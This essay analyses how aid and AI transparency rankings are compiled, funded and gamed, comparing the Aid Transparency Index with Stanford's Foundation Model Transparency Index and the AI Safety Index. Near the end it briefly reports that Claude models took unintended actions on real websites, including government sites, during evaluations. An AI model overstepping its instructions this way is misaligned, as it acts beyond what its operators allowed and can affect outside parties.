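Publish What You Fund assesses each donor twice, a few months apart, and only the second assessment counts. Each time, its software tests the donor's IATI files and staff read samples of them. If an item is missing from the files or fails the tests, staff look for it on the donor's website. To keep this manageable, they normally check at least five projects in the country that receives the most aid from that donor.

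A donor can predict which country Publish What You Fund will check, because it bases the choice on published OECD statistics. The donor could then keep full records on its website for that country and neglect the rest. The damage is limited, since information outside the IATI format earns at most half the points on most indicators, but choosing the country at random would remove the temptation with few drawbacks.

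Between the two assessments, staff tell the donor what failed and why. In its information pack for donors, *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process*, Publish What You Fund promises to keep the first scores private and gives donors three months to act on them. Donors would often want to fix the faults anyway. Forster (2025), in *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here’s what it means*, writes that staff reviewed 18,500 data points and documents by hand for the 2024 edition, and found duplicated records and whole datasets that nobody had updated for years. The process took six months for 50 donors, according to Devex's *The world's donors are more transparent than before, new index shows* (2024). Because staff sample the data again at the end, a donor gains little by rewriting only the few project descriptions that staff criticised.

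Publish What You Fund's *2024 Aid Transparency Index* (2024) thanks 29 independent experts who reviewed the assessments of individual donors. The charity chooses these volunteers for their knowledge of aid transparency and of the donor or its country. A reviewer can dispute a score or point to a document that staff missed, and the donor can then respond. The charity normally makes the final decision, but if its staff cannot agree on whether a sampled item passes, an outside academic decides.

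For 2026 the charity also rechecked any indicator whose score had moved by more than 25% since 2024, in case its software had misread the files. This recheck can't catch a mistake the charity made in both years. Two researchers calculated the final scores separately.

### The rush of July 2013

In 2013, the charity collected data from April until 31 July, and donors could follow their provisional scores online during that time. *Impact of the Aid Transparency Index* (Heller, 2013) describes a flurry of activity and phone calls in the final days. Of the roughly 2,000 packages of IATI data the charity was tracking, 37% changed in the last week of July. Ten organisations had begun publishing in the format since April, and nine donors had significantly improved their data. Heller, who reviewed some of that year's assessments and admitted to being biased, thought this was what a good index should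 do.

The 37% is weaker evidence of a rush than it looks, because a donor that updates its files every month might have changed them at the end of July anyway, and correcting a single date probably counted as a change. Heller gives no figure for an ordinary week, so the 37% doesn't show how much of the activity the deadline caused. It also doesn't show how much gave readers new information.

The ten new publishers are better evidence, because by August anyone could download files that had not existed in that format in March. One of them, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, went from publishing nothing in the format to first place in the index that October. Its score rose because it had published the data, which is what the charity wanted, though a critic could call such a rapid rise gaming.

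If the new publishers had let their files go stale after the scoring, that would have been gaming, but at least one did not. The African Development Bank, another of the ten, has published since June 2013 and now updates its whole portfolio every month, according to its statement on allAfrica. It has come first in the last three editions. The bank is describing its own record, and it is the most successful of the ten, so the others may have done worse. On balance, though, the new publishers look like an intended effect of the ranking, while some of the changes to existing files may have been tidying that donors did not keep up.

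### What taking part adds to a company's score

The Stanford team spent about a year on its 2025 index. It wrote the indicators in the first three months, had outside researchers comment on them in the spring, and then asked each company for a report addressing all 100 indicators. Companies had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for an extension. Seven sent a report, half as many as the year before. The researchers wrote reports for six others, using company websites, technical papers, code repositories and documents filed with regulators.

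The team's two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers, which left 138 to discuss. Some of that agreement could be chance. The first scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two people who each gave points to a random 31% of the questions would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). The scorers' agreement was about three quarters of the way from that level to complete agreement ((0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75), which is good for a task that involves judgement. But two scorers can agree and both be wrong, for example if they overlooked the same document.

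The companies' replies help catch that kind of mistake. The team sent every company its scored report, including companies that had not written their own, and asked for a first response within a week. Many companies followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. Wan and colleagues report that companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators and gained an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, with 19. Since the final scores averaged 40.69, nearly a quarter of the average company's points came after the first scoring.

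Some of those points may have corrected the measurement, because the team had missed a document. Others may have come from companies publishing something new to earn the point, in which case the index led to more disclosure. A scorer might also have given in to a company that argued hard enough. The average gain combines all of these, but whoever compiles an index could separate them by recording the reason for every change and publishing the first score next to the final one.

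Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others:

| Company wrote the report | Score | Stanford team wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | Alibaba and DeepSeek (average) | 29 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Mistral | 18 |
| Google | 41 | Midjourney | 14 |
| Amazon | 39 | xAI | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | | |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| **Average of seven** | **54** | **Average of six** | **25** |

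Wan and colleagues mainly attribute the gap to information that only a company can provide, such as how it organises the staff who build its model. On 59% of the upstream indicators, which cover data, labour and computing, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. The same was true of 17% of the indicators about the model and 22% of the downstream ones.

But the companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. To test this, the team looked at six indicators that a report could do little to change, because a company can earn the point only by releasing something anyone can find, such as the model's weights or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. That is a gap of 18 percentage points, compared with 29 on the whole index. If these figures are taken literally, more than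 half of the overall gap would have existed without the reports. Six indicators are too few to settle this, particularly as they include the terms of use, which every company publishes.

Anthropic didn't write a report, but its staff discussed the scores with the team at length, and it finished above Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written one. A company that already publishes a lot can evidently score well by correcting someone else's account of it.

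Readers who compare xAI with OpenAI are therefore comparing scores that the team reached in different ways. A silent company's lower score is partly a penalty for not taking part, which may be useful if it persuades the company to join in. But it also gives the company a fair reason to dispute its score. A compiler could avoid this problem by scoring every company once from public sources and again after it has taken part. The difference would show what each company discloses only when asked.

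### Using an AI agent to search for evidence

Searches of public information miss things, so for the six companies that sent no report, the Stanford team also ran an AI agent and compared its findings with those of the researchers. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to search and read documents on its own.

On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It did better than the researchers on five of the six companies and tied on Alibaba, where each found information the other had missed on 16 indicators. Some of Alibaba's documentation was in Chinese, which may explain why both missed so much, although a Chinese speaker on the team had searched for it.

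The agent was good at finding facts scattered across many web pages, such as how a company enforces its rules for users. For each company, it found extra information on 3 to 14 downstream indicators. It added almost nothing on upstream indicators and missed up to eight, which the team attributes to the need to read a few technical documents closely. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so an expert had to check everything it found.

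These results raise a doubt about the index's first edition in 2023, when the researchers relied on their own searches before sending companies their scores. If they overlooked as much then, some companies' low scores may have reflected poor searching as well as secrecy, though extra information doesn't always earn a point. The agent ran on a model from 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so a new one would probably miss less. Cheap searches would also let a compiler check every month, instead of once a year, whether companies keep their disclosures up to date.

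The agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies it investigated. There is no sign that this helped Anthropic, and the researchers reviewed the agent's findings. Still, running the same search on models from two rival developers would be an easy precaution.

### A survey and seven graders

The Future of Life Institute relies less on exchanges with companies. For the July 2026 AI Safety Index, it collected public documents and test results until 3 June and sent companies a survey about matters outsiders can rarely discover, such as whistleblower protections and the use of outside evaluators. Its seven experts then graded the companies. In its summary of the method, the institute mentions no step between collecting evidence and grading, and it offers an email address for corrections. A company that thinks a reviewer has misread its policy may therefore have to complain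 after newspapers have reported the grade.

Survey answers have the same weakness as the reports that companies write for Stanford. A company that answers can describe a whistleblower policy that nobody outside the company has seen, and one that declines leaves the reviewers with whatever is public. The Institute could measure how much the survey answers change the grades by having the reviewers grade the public evidence first, then grade again after seeing the survey.

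Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain and explains the grade in writing, but the Institute publishes only the average grades. Keeping individual grades confidential makes it harder for a company to pressure a particular reviewer, which was a real danger for the people who supplied data to Doing Business. It also hides how far the reviewers disagree, and that disagreement can decide a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If all six domains and seven reviewers count equally, one reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain would have added 1 ÷ (6 × 7) = 0.024 points, enough for the C+. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would warn readers about such close results and still protect the reviewers.

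### Charging the organisations in the ranking

The Aid Transparency Index costs about $300,000 a year, according to Forster. Foundations paid for it at first, and then IATI did, while the European Commission and the UK's aid ministry contributed smaller amounts. *Why do you select more than one agency for some donors?* (Trembath, 2019), a web page that the charity has since updated, describes the index as "philanthropically funded" until 2024, which leaves out the donors that helped pay for their own assessment.

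IATI's funding may have been the more important conflict of interest, because donors can earn full marks on most indicators only by using IATI's format. The charity has its own good reasons to favour that format, but readers should know about the funding.

Funding was never secure, and Devex reported that the charity had warned of closure around the time of the 2022 edition. Forster attributes the cancellation in March 2025 to the benefits of a ranking being spread so widely that no funder can show that its grant produced a particular result. By June the charity had changed its funding model and revived the index, according to *How the Aid Transparency Index rose from the dead* (Ainsworth, 2025). The French Development Agency, which had received only a "fair" rating in 2024, gave what Cavenett calls "pivotal" support.

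Organisations that sign up now pay £17,000 a year for two years, whatever their size. In return they get the private first assessment, detailed feedback, training and help with publicity. At about $1.30 to the pound, the fee is $22,100 a year, so the charity needs about 14 organisations to cover its costs. Those that score at least 40 out of 100 also receive a seal of accreditation, but 40 is the bottom of the "fair" band, so a seal does not mean that a donor is especially transparent.

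Publish What You Fund has taken some sensible precautions. Its assessors take no part in discussions about money, every organisation signs the same contract, and the charity reserves the right to disclose emails from the assessment period and to comment publicly on organisations that pay. It refers donors to outside experts instead of repairing their data itself, whereas the World Bank sold governments advice on improving the conditions that Doing Business scored. But the charity still sells feedback that used to be free, and its assessors must know who has paid, because only those donors receive their feedback.

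The most important safeguard is that the charity still ranks large government donors that refuse to pay, so they can't avoid an embarrassing score by refusing. But the rule covers only the major bilateral donors from the 2024 edition, so a multilateral body that expected to do badly could apparently stay out by not signing up. Some of the multilateral bodies that took the top five places in 2026 also led the index in 2024 and would have ranked as high anyway, but readers cannot assume that the 2026 group is typical of such bodies.

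An organisation taking part for the first time can see its final score before deciding whether to appear in the ranking. If it declines, the charity publishes only a short description. This option lasts for one cycle and may persuade cautious organisations to start publishing data, but it also means that the newcomers in the ranking will tend to be the ones that did well.

Donors that do not pay are at a disadvantage, even though the charity scores them by the same rules. They can still respond to the findings of the website search and send in evidence, but they get no feedback on their IATI files. The charity also publishes only their overall score and five component scores, not the results for each of the 35 indicators, so a finance ministry or a journalist cannot see exactly where they lost points, and nobody outside can check the scoring. This is a strange choice for an organisation that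 campaigns for transparency. The charity could charge for advice and still publish every result for free.

In describing its 2026 procedure, the charity warned that paying donors might rise and others fall because of the feedback alone. The average for organisations in both editions fell only slightly, from 62.7 to 62.1, according to the African Development Bank's statement, but that could hide a rise in one group and a fall in the other. Separate averages for payers and non-payers would better show how much the feedback helped.

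The charity also helps paying organisations to promote themselves. In the weeks before the 2026 launch, it published friendly interviews with the French agency and with Australia's minister for international development (Cavenett, 2026, *Why does Australia support aid transparency?*). Neither interview could change a score, but a charity that needs its customers to renew has a reason to be polite about them. So far it has still criticised donors by name. After the launch, Forster listed documents that Germany, the UK and the US had failed to publish, including any policy explaining how the State Department decides where aid goes.

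This funding model would be riskier in AI, where there are far fewer organisations to charge. If the seven companies that sent reports to Stanford in 2025 split a $300,000 budget equally, each would pay a seventh, twice the share each donor pays when there are 14. Losing one company's fee could put the compiler out of business, even though the amount would be trivial for a company like Google.

### Interests behind the AI rankings

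Wan and colleagues do not charge companies, and they declare their connections with them in detail. Percy Liang, a senior member of the team, was once a postdoctoral researcher at Google and co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open models. This gives him a commercial interest in openness, though only one of the 100 indicators covers whether a company releases its model's weights. Other members had worked for Meta or interned at Google.

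Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores. Rishi Bommasani reviewed Klyman's work independently. But people usually accept a job some time before they start it, and companies were still disputing their scores in August and September. The date Klyman began discussing the job with Google would therefore have been more useful to readers than the start date.

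The Stanford group that hosts the index also has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM ranked first. The team states that these ties did not affect the results. Readers can check this against the published answers, including IBM's figures on what its model cost. This protects against bias better than a declaration of interests, which shows where bias might occur but not whether it did.

Bommasani also has a policy interest. He helped write the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the index compares companies that signed it with those that did not. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to the code, because the code came out partway through the assessment.

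The Future of Life Institute campaigns much more openly. Its recommendations for improving scores include that OpenAI and Google DeepMind align their public-policy positions with their stated safety commitments, and that Anthropic restore its earlier pledge on pausing development. A safety index can reasonably consider lobbying and pledges, but a company can now raise its grade partly by moving closer to the publisher's politics.

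Several of the reviewers have strong public views too. David Krueger, one of the seven, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Institute published with the grades. Another, Yi Zeng, runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and graded three Chinese companies, so he may be both unusually well informed and unusually exposed to pressure. A panel stricter than most experts would lower every company's grade but might not change their order. Strong views on a single issue, such as some reviewers' objections to Anthropic's military work, are more likely to change the order because companies differ in how involved they are in that issue.

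The Institute publishes biographies listing the reviewers' main positions, but it doesn't publish a statement like Stanford's about past jobs and consulting for the ranked companies. Neither the Stanford paper nor the Institute's page about its index lists who paid for the work, although the Stanford team asks companies to disclose their five largest government contracts.

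## Judging whether AI developers have disclosed more

Nobody has tested the AI rankings against an outside measure, as Honig and Weaver did for aid donors, so the main evidence is the Stanford team's own scores. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. These scores may not show whether disclosure rose and fell, because the team changed its methods after 2023, and in 2025 it also changed its questions and many of the companies it scored.

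### Why the average fell in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine of them in both years. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63. They included the top scorer of 2024, a collaboration between BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which got 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The overall average would have fallen sharply even if every returning company had kept its score.

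The returning companies' scores come from Wan and colleagues and, for 2024, from their reported changes:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
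| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average of the nine** | | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a drop of about six points. The change in which companies were scored therefore explains roughly 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average.

That average understates the typical company's decline because the companies' scores diverged. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other seven lost a combined 102. The median of the nine fell from 55 to 41.

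The team also collected its evidence differently in 2025. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher. The seven that wrote reports in both years averaged 56.0 in 2024 and 54.1 in 2025. Mistral's 37-point drop is especially hard to interpret because the team also scored a different kind of model. The 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, and the 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights Mistral keeps private.

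The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, nine were unchanged, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones. To stop giving points for empty answers, the team made many points harder to earn, so a company could have published as much as before and scored lower. Scoring a few of the 2025 reports against the old indicators as well would have shown roughly how much harder the new test was. Without that, nobody can say how much of the remaining six-point fall reflects companies becoming more secretive.

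### How much of the 2024 rise was new information

The rise from 37 to 58 is easier to analyse because both editions used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, so the rise did not come mainly from a change in which companies were scored.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index changed its method between 2023 and 2024, from searching for public information to asking companies for reports. Companies know where their own documents are, so their scores could rise without their publishing anything new. To account for this, the team recorded which information was already public before it began the 2024 edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without this information,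 the average would have been about 44, some seven points above 2023. Those seven points may come from documents the researchers had missed in 2023, from newer models or from changes in which companies were scored.

About two thirds of the 2024 rise was therefore new disclosure. Its link to the index is unusually direct because the information first appeared in reports companies wrote for the Stanford team, or in documents they created or updated during the process. Some companies might have published the same facts later anyway, but the index at least determined when they did.

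AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells mainly to businesses, is the best example of increased disclosure. Its score rose from 25 to 75, although the team scored the same model, Jurassic-2, on the same indicators both times. During the process, the company released its first model card, a standard document describing what a model is and how it performs, for Jurassic-2. The team had already scored the model in 2023, so the model's launch does not explain the card's timing.

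The team also scored Meta and OpenAI on the same models in both years. Meta gained six points and OpenAI one. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that OpenAI could not reliably detect text from GPT-4. Under the same indicators and public exposure, one company's score thus changed by 50 points and another's by one.

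### What kind of information companies added

The gains of 2024 varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Share of points earned, 2023 | Share of points earned, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for how the model behaves | 23% | 69% |
| Computing power | 17% | 51% |
| Human labour used for data | 17% | 50% |
| Rules for users | 44% | 57% |
| Training data | 20% | 34% |
| Outside access to training data | 20% | 7% |

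Six companies disclosed new information about how much computing power they had used, and four did so about energy. The disclosures about computing power are the most impressive because the information is commercially sensitive and hard for outsiders to work out. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) presents them as the main example of companies disclosing more because of the index.

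Writer, for instance, reported that it trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would total about 1.8 million chip-hours (1,024 × 74 × 24), twice the reported figure. Perhaps half the chips were idle, or someone made a mistake. Publishing the figures let an outsider notice the discrepancy, so disclosure can be useful even when it is wrong.

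Other gains took companies much less effort. The score for data labour rose partly because three developers said that they used no workers from outside their own organisations. Without those three, the figure for 2024 would be 36%. Such a statement is informative if true, but it is a much easier way to earn points than publishing wages. Among the companies that said they used outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. The rules for model behaviour were also easy to disclose, since a company mainly had to say that it had rules and how it enforced them.

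Companies also mostly did the easy part within a subject. Twelve of the 14 developers described the risks of their models, and eight gave demonstrations. Only five had evaluated their models for unintentional harm, such as bias, and four for deliberate misuse. One would expect this pattern from companies trying to collect points with as little effort as possible, but also from any company short of time, whether or not anyone was scoring it.

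There is a little direct evidence of companies giving box-ticking answers, at least some of which earned no points. One indicator covered who had created the training data. AI21 Labs answered that most people on the internet are from industrialised countries, wealthy, younger and male. The team gave no point for this answer, which describes internet users rather than the company's dataset. Several companies said they paid data workers more than the local minimum wage but gave no figure, and they did not get the point for wages. Similar answers did earn points under looser indicators, such as the one on capabilities, until the team tightened the rules for 2025.

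The clearest case of new disclosure in 2025 concerns security. In 2023, many US developers promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study, which Wan and colleagues cite, found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed these commitments had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protective measures. The two groups differ, so the figures do not measure a change, but Wan and colleagues report that some of the eight made new disclosures because of the index. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

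The reports also record refusals to disclose. Companies once left indicators blank, but Amazon now states that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Google does the same for 30. A refusal earns no points, but legislators can see from it that the company understood the question, and sometimes why it would not answer.

### What companies stopped publishing

To compare like with like, Wan and colleagues looked at how the same companies' answers had changed on indicators that stayed the same. They found several cases in which a company had disclosed a fact in 2024 and no longer did so in 2025:

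| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Who supplied the computing power | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| Amazon | How it manages new versions | Version numbers, notice and time to switch | Does not publish its protocol |
| Meta | Chips used for training | 16,000 Nvidia A100s | Type of chip and total hours, but not the number of chips |

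These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score, since neither the change of companies nor the harder questions can explain them. But they do not show whether losses outnumber gains, and a company can lose a point without leaving readers worse informed. Meta's new answer gives 7.38 million hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, so the chips used at most about 5,200 megawatt-hours of electricity. Readers could not have calculated that from the number of chips alone. A company can also keep a point while giving less detail. AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for two kinds of chip in 2024, but only a rough total and a rough split between suppliers in 2025.

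Some losses of disclosure extended beyond a single indicator. In 2024, OpenAI earned a point on enforcement because its GPT-4 documentation explained that staff and automated systems looked for misuse and that the company could warn, suspend or ban users. Its documentation for o3, the model scored in 2025, says little more about enforcement than that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of content the model should avoid, but the company published no technical report or equivalent list for Llama 4.

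The ranking could not have prompted the Llama 2 report, which already existed when the team first scored Meta in 2023, and it did not stop Meta from abandoning such reports later. Wan and colleagues connect such losses with AI's change from a research field to a commercial market. That is plausible, but IBM also faced commercial pressure and disclosed more, becoming the only company to give outside parties access to its training data.

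Gains in AI developers' disclosure are probably fragile because developers write new documents for every model, often against a launch deadline, and can disclose less by simply leaving a section out. An aid donor that has connected its accounts to the IATI format, by contrast, can keep publishing with little effort and has to do something to stop. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5, for which Google published the model card and technical report late. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, and there is no sign that a low transparency score prompted them.

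### Why the largest companies score alike

The 2025 index included five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models: Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. They scored between 31 and 46 and ranked between fourth and ninth out of 13. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking particularly low but have little reason to aim for the top.

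The ranking may push companies to disclose enough to avoid the bottom, but not much more. A company at the bottom faces bad publicity, while one in the middle can point to several competitors that do no better. Press coverage may further reduce the pressure on companies in the middle. When the best score in the first edition was 54, Fortune (2023) reported that every company had failed.

The scores over three years only partly fit this explanation. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023, when scores ranged from 12 to 54, to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from Amazon, which rose from the bottom, as the explanation predicts, going from 12 to 41 after the first edition. The other four were 18 points apart in the first ranking in 2023 and 15 points apart in 2025.

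The companies may also score alike because they have similar lawyers, face similar lawsuits over training data and publish similar kinds of documents. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic did not. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum coordinates what its members disclose. Meta is also a member, but its results matched those of each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators.

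The five companies' average was 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025. The questions were harder in 2025, so the companies may have made some progress even though the 2023 and 2025 averages are nearly equal. But these averages are not evidence that three editions of the index made the largest developers much more open.

### Companies that declined to take part

In 2024, the team asked 19 developers for reports and 14 agreed. In 2025, it asked 23 and seven agreed. Stanford CRFM treats the drop as a sign that companies are engaging less. Declining may also be a way of responding to the ranking, since a company that expects a poor score can refuse to help.

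The record since 2023 does not suggest that a poor score usually drives companies away. Eight of the ten developers from the first edition took part again in 2024. The three that had scored well below the average were AI21 Labs, Amazon and Inflection. Inflection declined to take part again, but AI21 Labs and Amazon wrote reports and gained 50 and 29 points. Cohere, which had scored close to the average, also declined.

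The refusals of 2025 came mostly from companies that had never taken part. All seven companies that agreed had also written reports in 2024. At least four others wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025: Anthropic, Mistral, Microsoft and Stability AI. None of the companies that the team invited for the first time in 2025 agreed, whereas six of the nine first-time invitees had agreed the year before. The 2025 invitees knew they would have to answer 100 detailed questions, stricter than before, and would probably receive a low public score, which may have put some of them off. But they were also different kinds of companies, including Apple, Nvidia and several Chinese developers, and might have refused in any year.

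The reasons companies gave do not settle the matter. One said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. That argument is weak because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

The team scored Anthropic and Mistral without their reports but left Microsoft out, which gave companies a mixed lesson about declining. Microsoft had scored close to the average in 2024, so declining let it avoid the risk of a visible drop. A ranking's compilers can remove this advantage by promising to score every company from the previous edition that still releases models, as Publish What You Fund does with the major government donors. The extra searching would take time, though AI agents now reduce the work.

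### How companies use their scores

Some companies respond to the ranking itself. After the 2024 edition, AI21 advertised its rise from 25 to 75 on its website, alongside the lower scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said the result "underscores the reliability of our generative AI models". The index doesn't measure reliability, so the score didn't support that claim. Still, the advertisement shows that at least one developer thought buyers would care, which is the customer pressure the index's designers hoped for.

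*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that some developers said they took part because customers asked about the transparency of their products. Others said they already shared more with customers than they could publish. If this is common, the index may lead companies to give paying clients good information in private while the public learns little. The score would not reflect those private disclosures because it counts only public information.

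The team also asked companies why they withheld information. Some had the facts but feared lawsuits or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others had never collected the facts, or needed approval from engineers, lawyers, product managers and executives to release them. A ranking seems better suited to the second group, because it gives an employee who wants to publish something a deadline and a reason to ask for approval. It does much less to persuade a legal department that a list of training data is safe to release.

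### The AI Safety Index since 2024

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. Between the two latest, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Changes in rank do not show how much a company changed. xAI could have lost places because others improved, although its grade was also a fail, as were DeepSeek's and Mistral's. The reviewers' comments are more useful. They credit Meta with now giving more detail in its safety framework about how it identifies and models risks. They also note that Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but that the company enforces an agreement that stops people from criticising it. For xAI, they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and judged the risk levels in its framework to be effectively non-binding.

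xAI's case suggests that expert grading gives some protection against box-ticking. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. xAI's rating still fell, even though its document was longer.

The Institute attributes the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines. That explanation is more credible because the Institute had an incentive to credit its own ranking instead. Some frameworks still lack measurable limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

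As the documents grew longer, some of the promises in them became weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. These four companies also hold the top four places. If they all weaken their pledges, their order need not change, so a company that cares only about its rank has no reason to worry about weakening a pledge when its rivals do the same. Grades based on a fixed standard can reflect such a change, but only if the reviewers apply the same standard in every edition.

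The weakened pledges do not necessarily mean less transparency. Outsiders know about Anthropic's change because the company published a new version of its framework, which the reviewers could compare with the old one. A ranking should reward that disclosure, and the Institute's panel gave Anthropic its best grade for information sharing while criticising the change itself.

Meta's results also show that either index alone can mislead readers about how open a developer has become. Meta lost 29 points in the Stanford index in 2025, then rose two places in the Institute's ranking in July 2026. Its Stanford score fell mainly because it published less about how it had built and tested its new model, whereas the Institute credited its policy for dealing with severe risks.

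The latest edition on the Stanford index's website is from December 2025, so its scores don't yet cover models released in 2026 or any improvement or decline since then.

### Disclosures that no indicator asked for

Developers also publish information that earns them no points. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health, a subject that none of the 100 Stanford indicators covers. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The Stanford indicators on incidents cover security breaches and misuse, not models that overstep their instructions during the company's own tests.

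Such reports show that companies have motives for publishing besides their ranking, such as warning competitors, getting ahead of a news story or satisfying their own staff. They also mean that a score can fall while overall disclosure holds steady or grows, if companies have moved their effort to subjects that the index does not cover. Moving effort toward the subjects it does cover could likewise raise a score without any increase in overall disclosure. The index's compilers could check for such shifts by listing important disclosures that fall outside the indicators, and could add the best of them to the next edition.

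Voluntary reports are limited because the company chooses the subject. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently promised to be "extremely transparent" and that Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, wrote that the public deserves to know what is going on. She asks them to start with one number that the companies already know, the computing power used to train each model. The Stanford team had been asking for it since 2023. In the 2025 edition, only IBM and Writer disclosed the figure for their final training run.

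### How much credit the rankings deserve

The index should get most of the credit for the new facts that companies published during its 2024 edition, because they were answers to its questions and, for most of them, no other cause is as likely. The 14 developers made 233 such disclosures, with a disproportionate share coming from smaller companies. New information made up about half of the score at AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. The rise of IBM and Writer in 2025 is weaker evidence of the index's effect because Wan and colleagues do not say how much of it came from new information, though companies do not usually write 100 detailed answers unprompted.

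It is much harder to tell whether the rankings changed what developers publish when nobody sends them a questionnaire, because no study has compared ranked developers with unranked ones. The Stanford team came closest in 2024, when it borrowed an idea from research on face recognition. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three had reduced their gaps considerably, while the two new companies had gaps about as large as those found in the first audit. This is good evidence that the first audit led to the change, rather than a general improvement in the technology.

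The Stanford team made the same comparison and found no such difference. The six developers it scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only about one point below the eight it had scored before. If the first ranking had shamed companies into publishing more, or taught them to, the eight should have been well ahead.

The ranking may still have had an effect, because the six were not really an unranked group. They had volunteered, knew that the team would publish their scores, and had the same chance to disclose new facts in their reports. The result suggests that the effect comes from answering the questions rather than from having been ranked before.

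In 2025, the four newcomers averaged 21.5 and the nine returning companies averaged 49.2, but none of the newcomers had written a report. The two returning companies that also had not written one, Anthropic (46) and Mistral (18), averaged 32. Their scores are too far apart for that average to mean much.

Interviews could help fill the gap. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites a study by Kogen (2022) of Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed, among others, representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the ranking had a clear influence. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI developers, whose employees could explain, for example, why Meta stopped writing technical reports. One weakness of interviews, already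 seen in aid, is that the people who know a ranking best are often those who care most about it.

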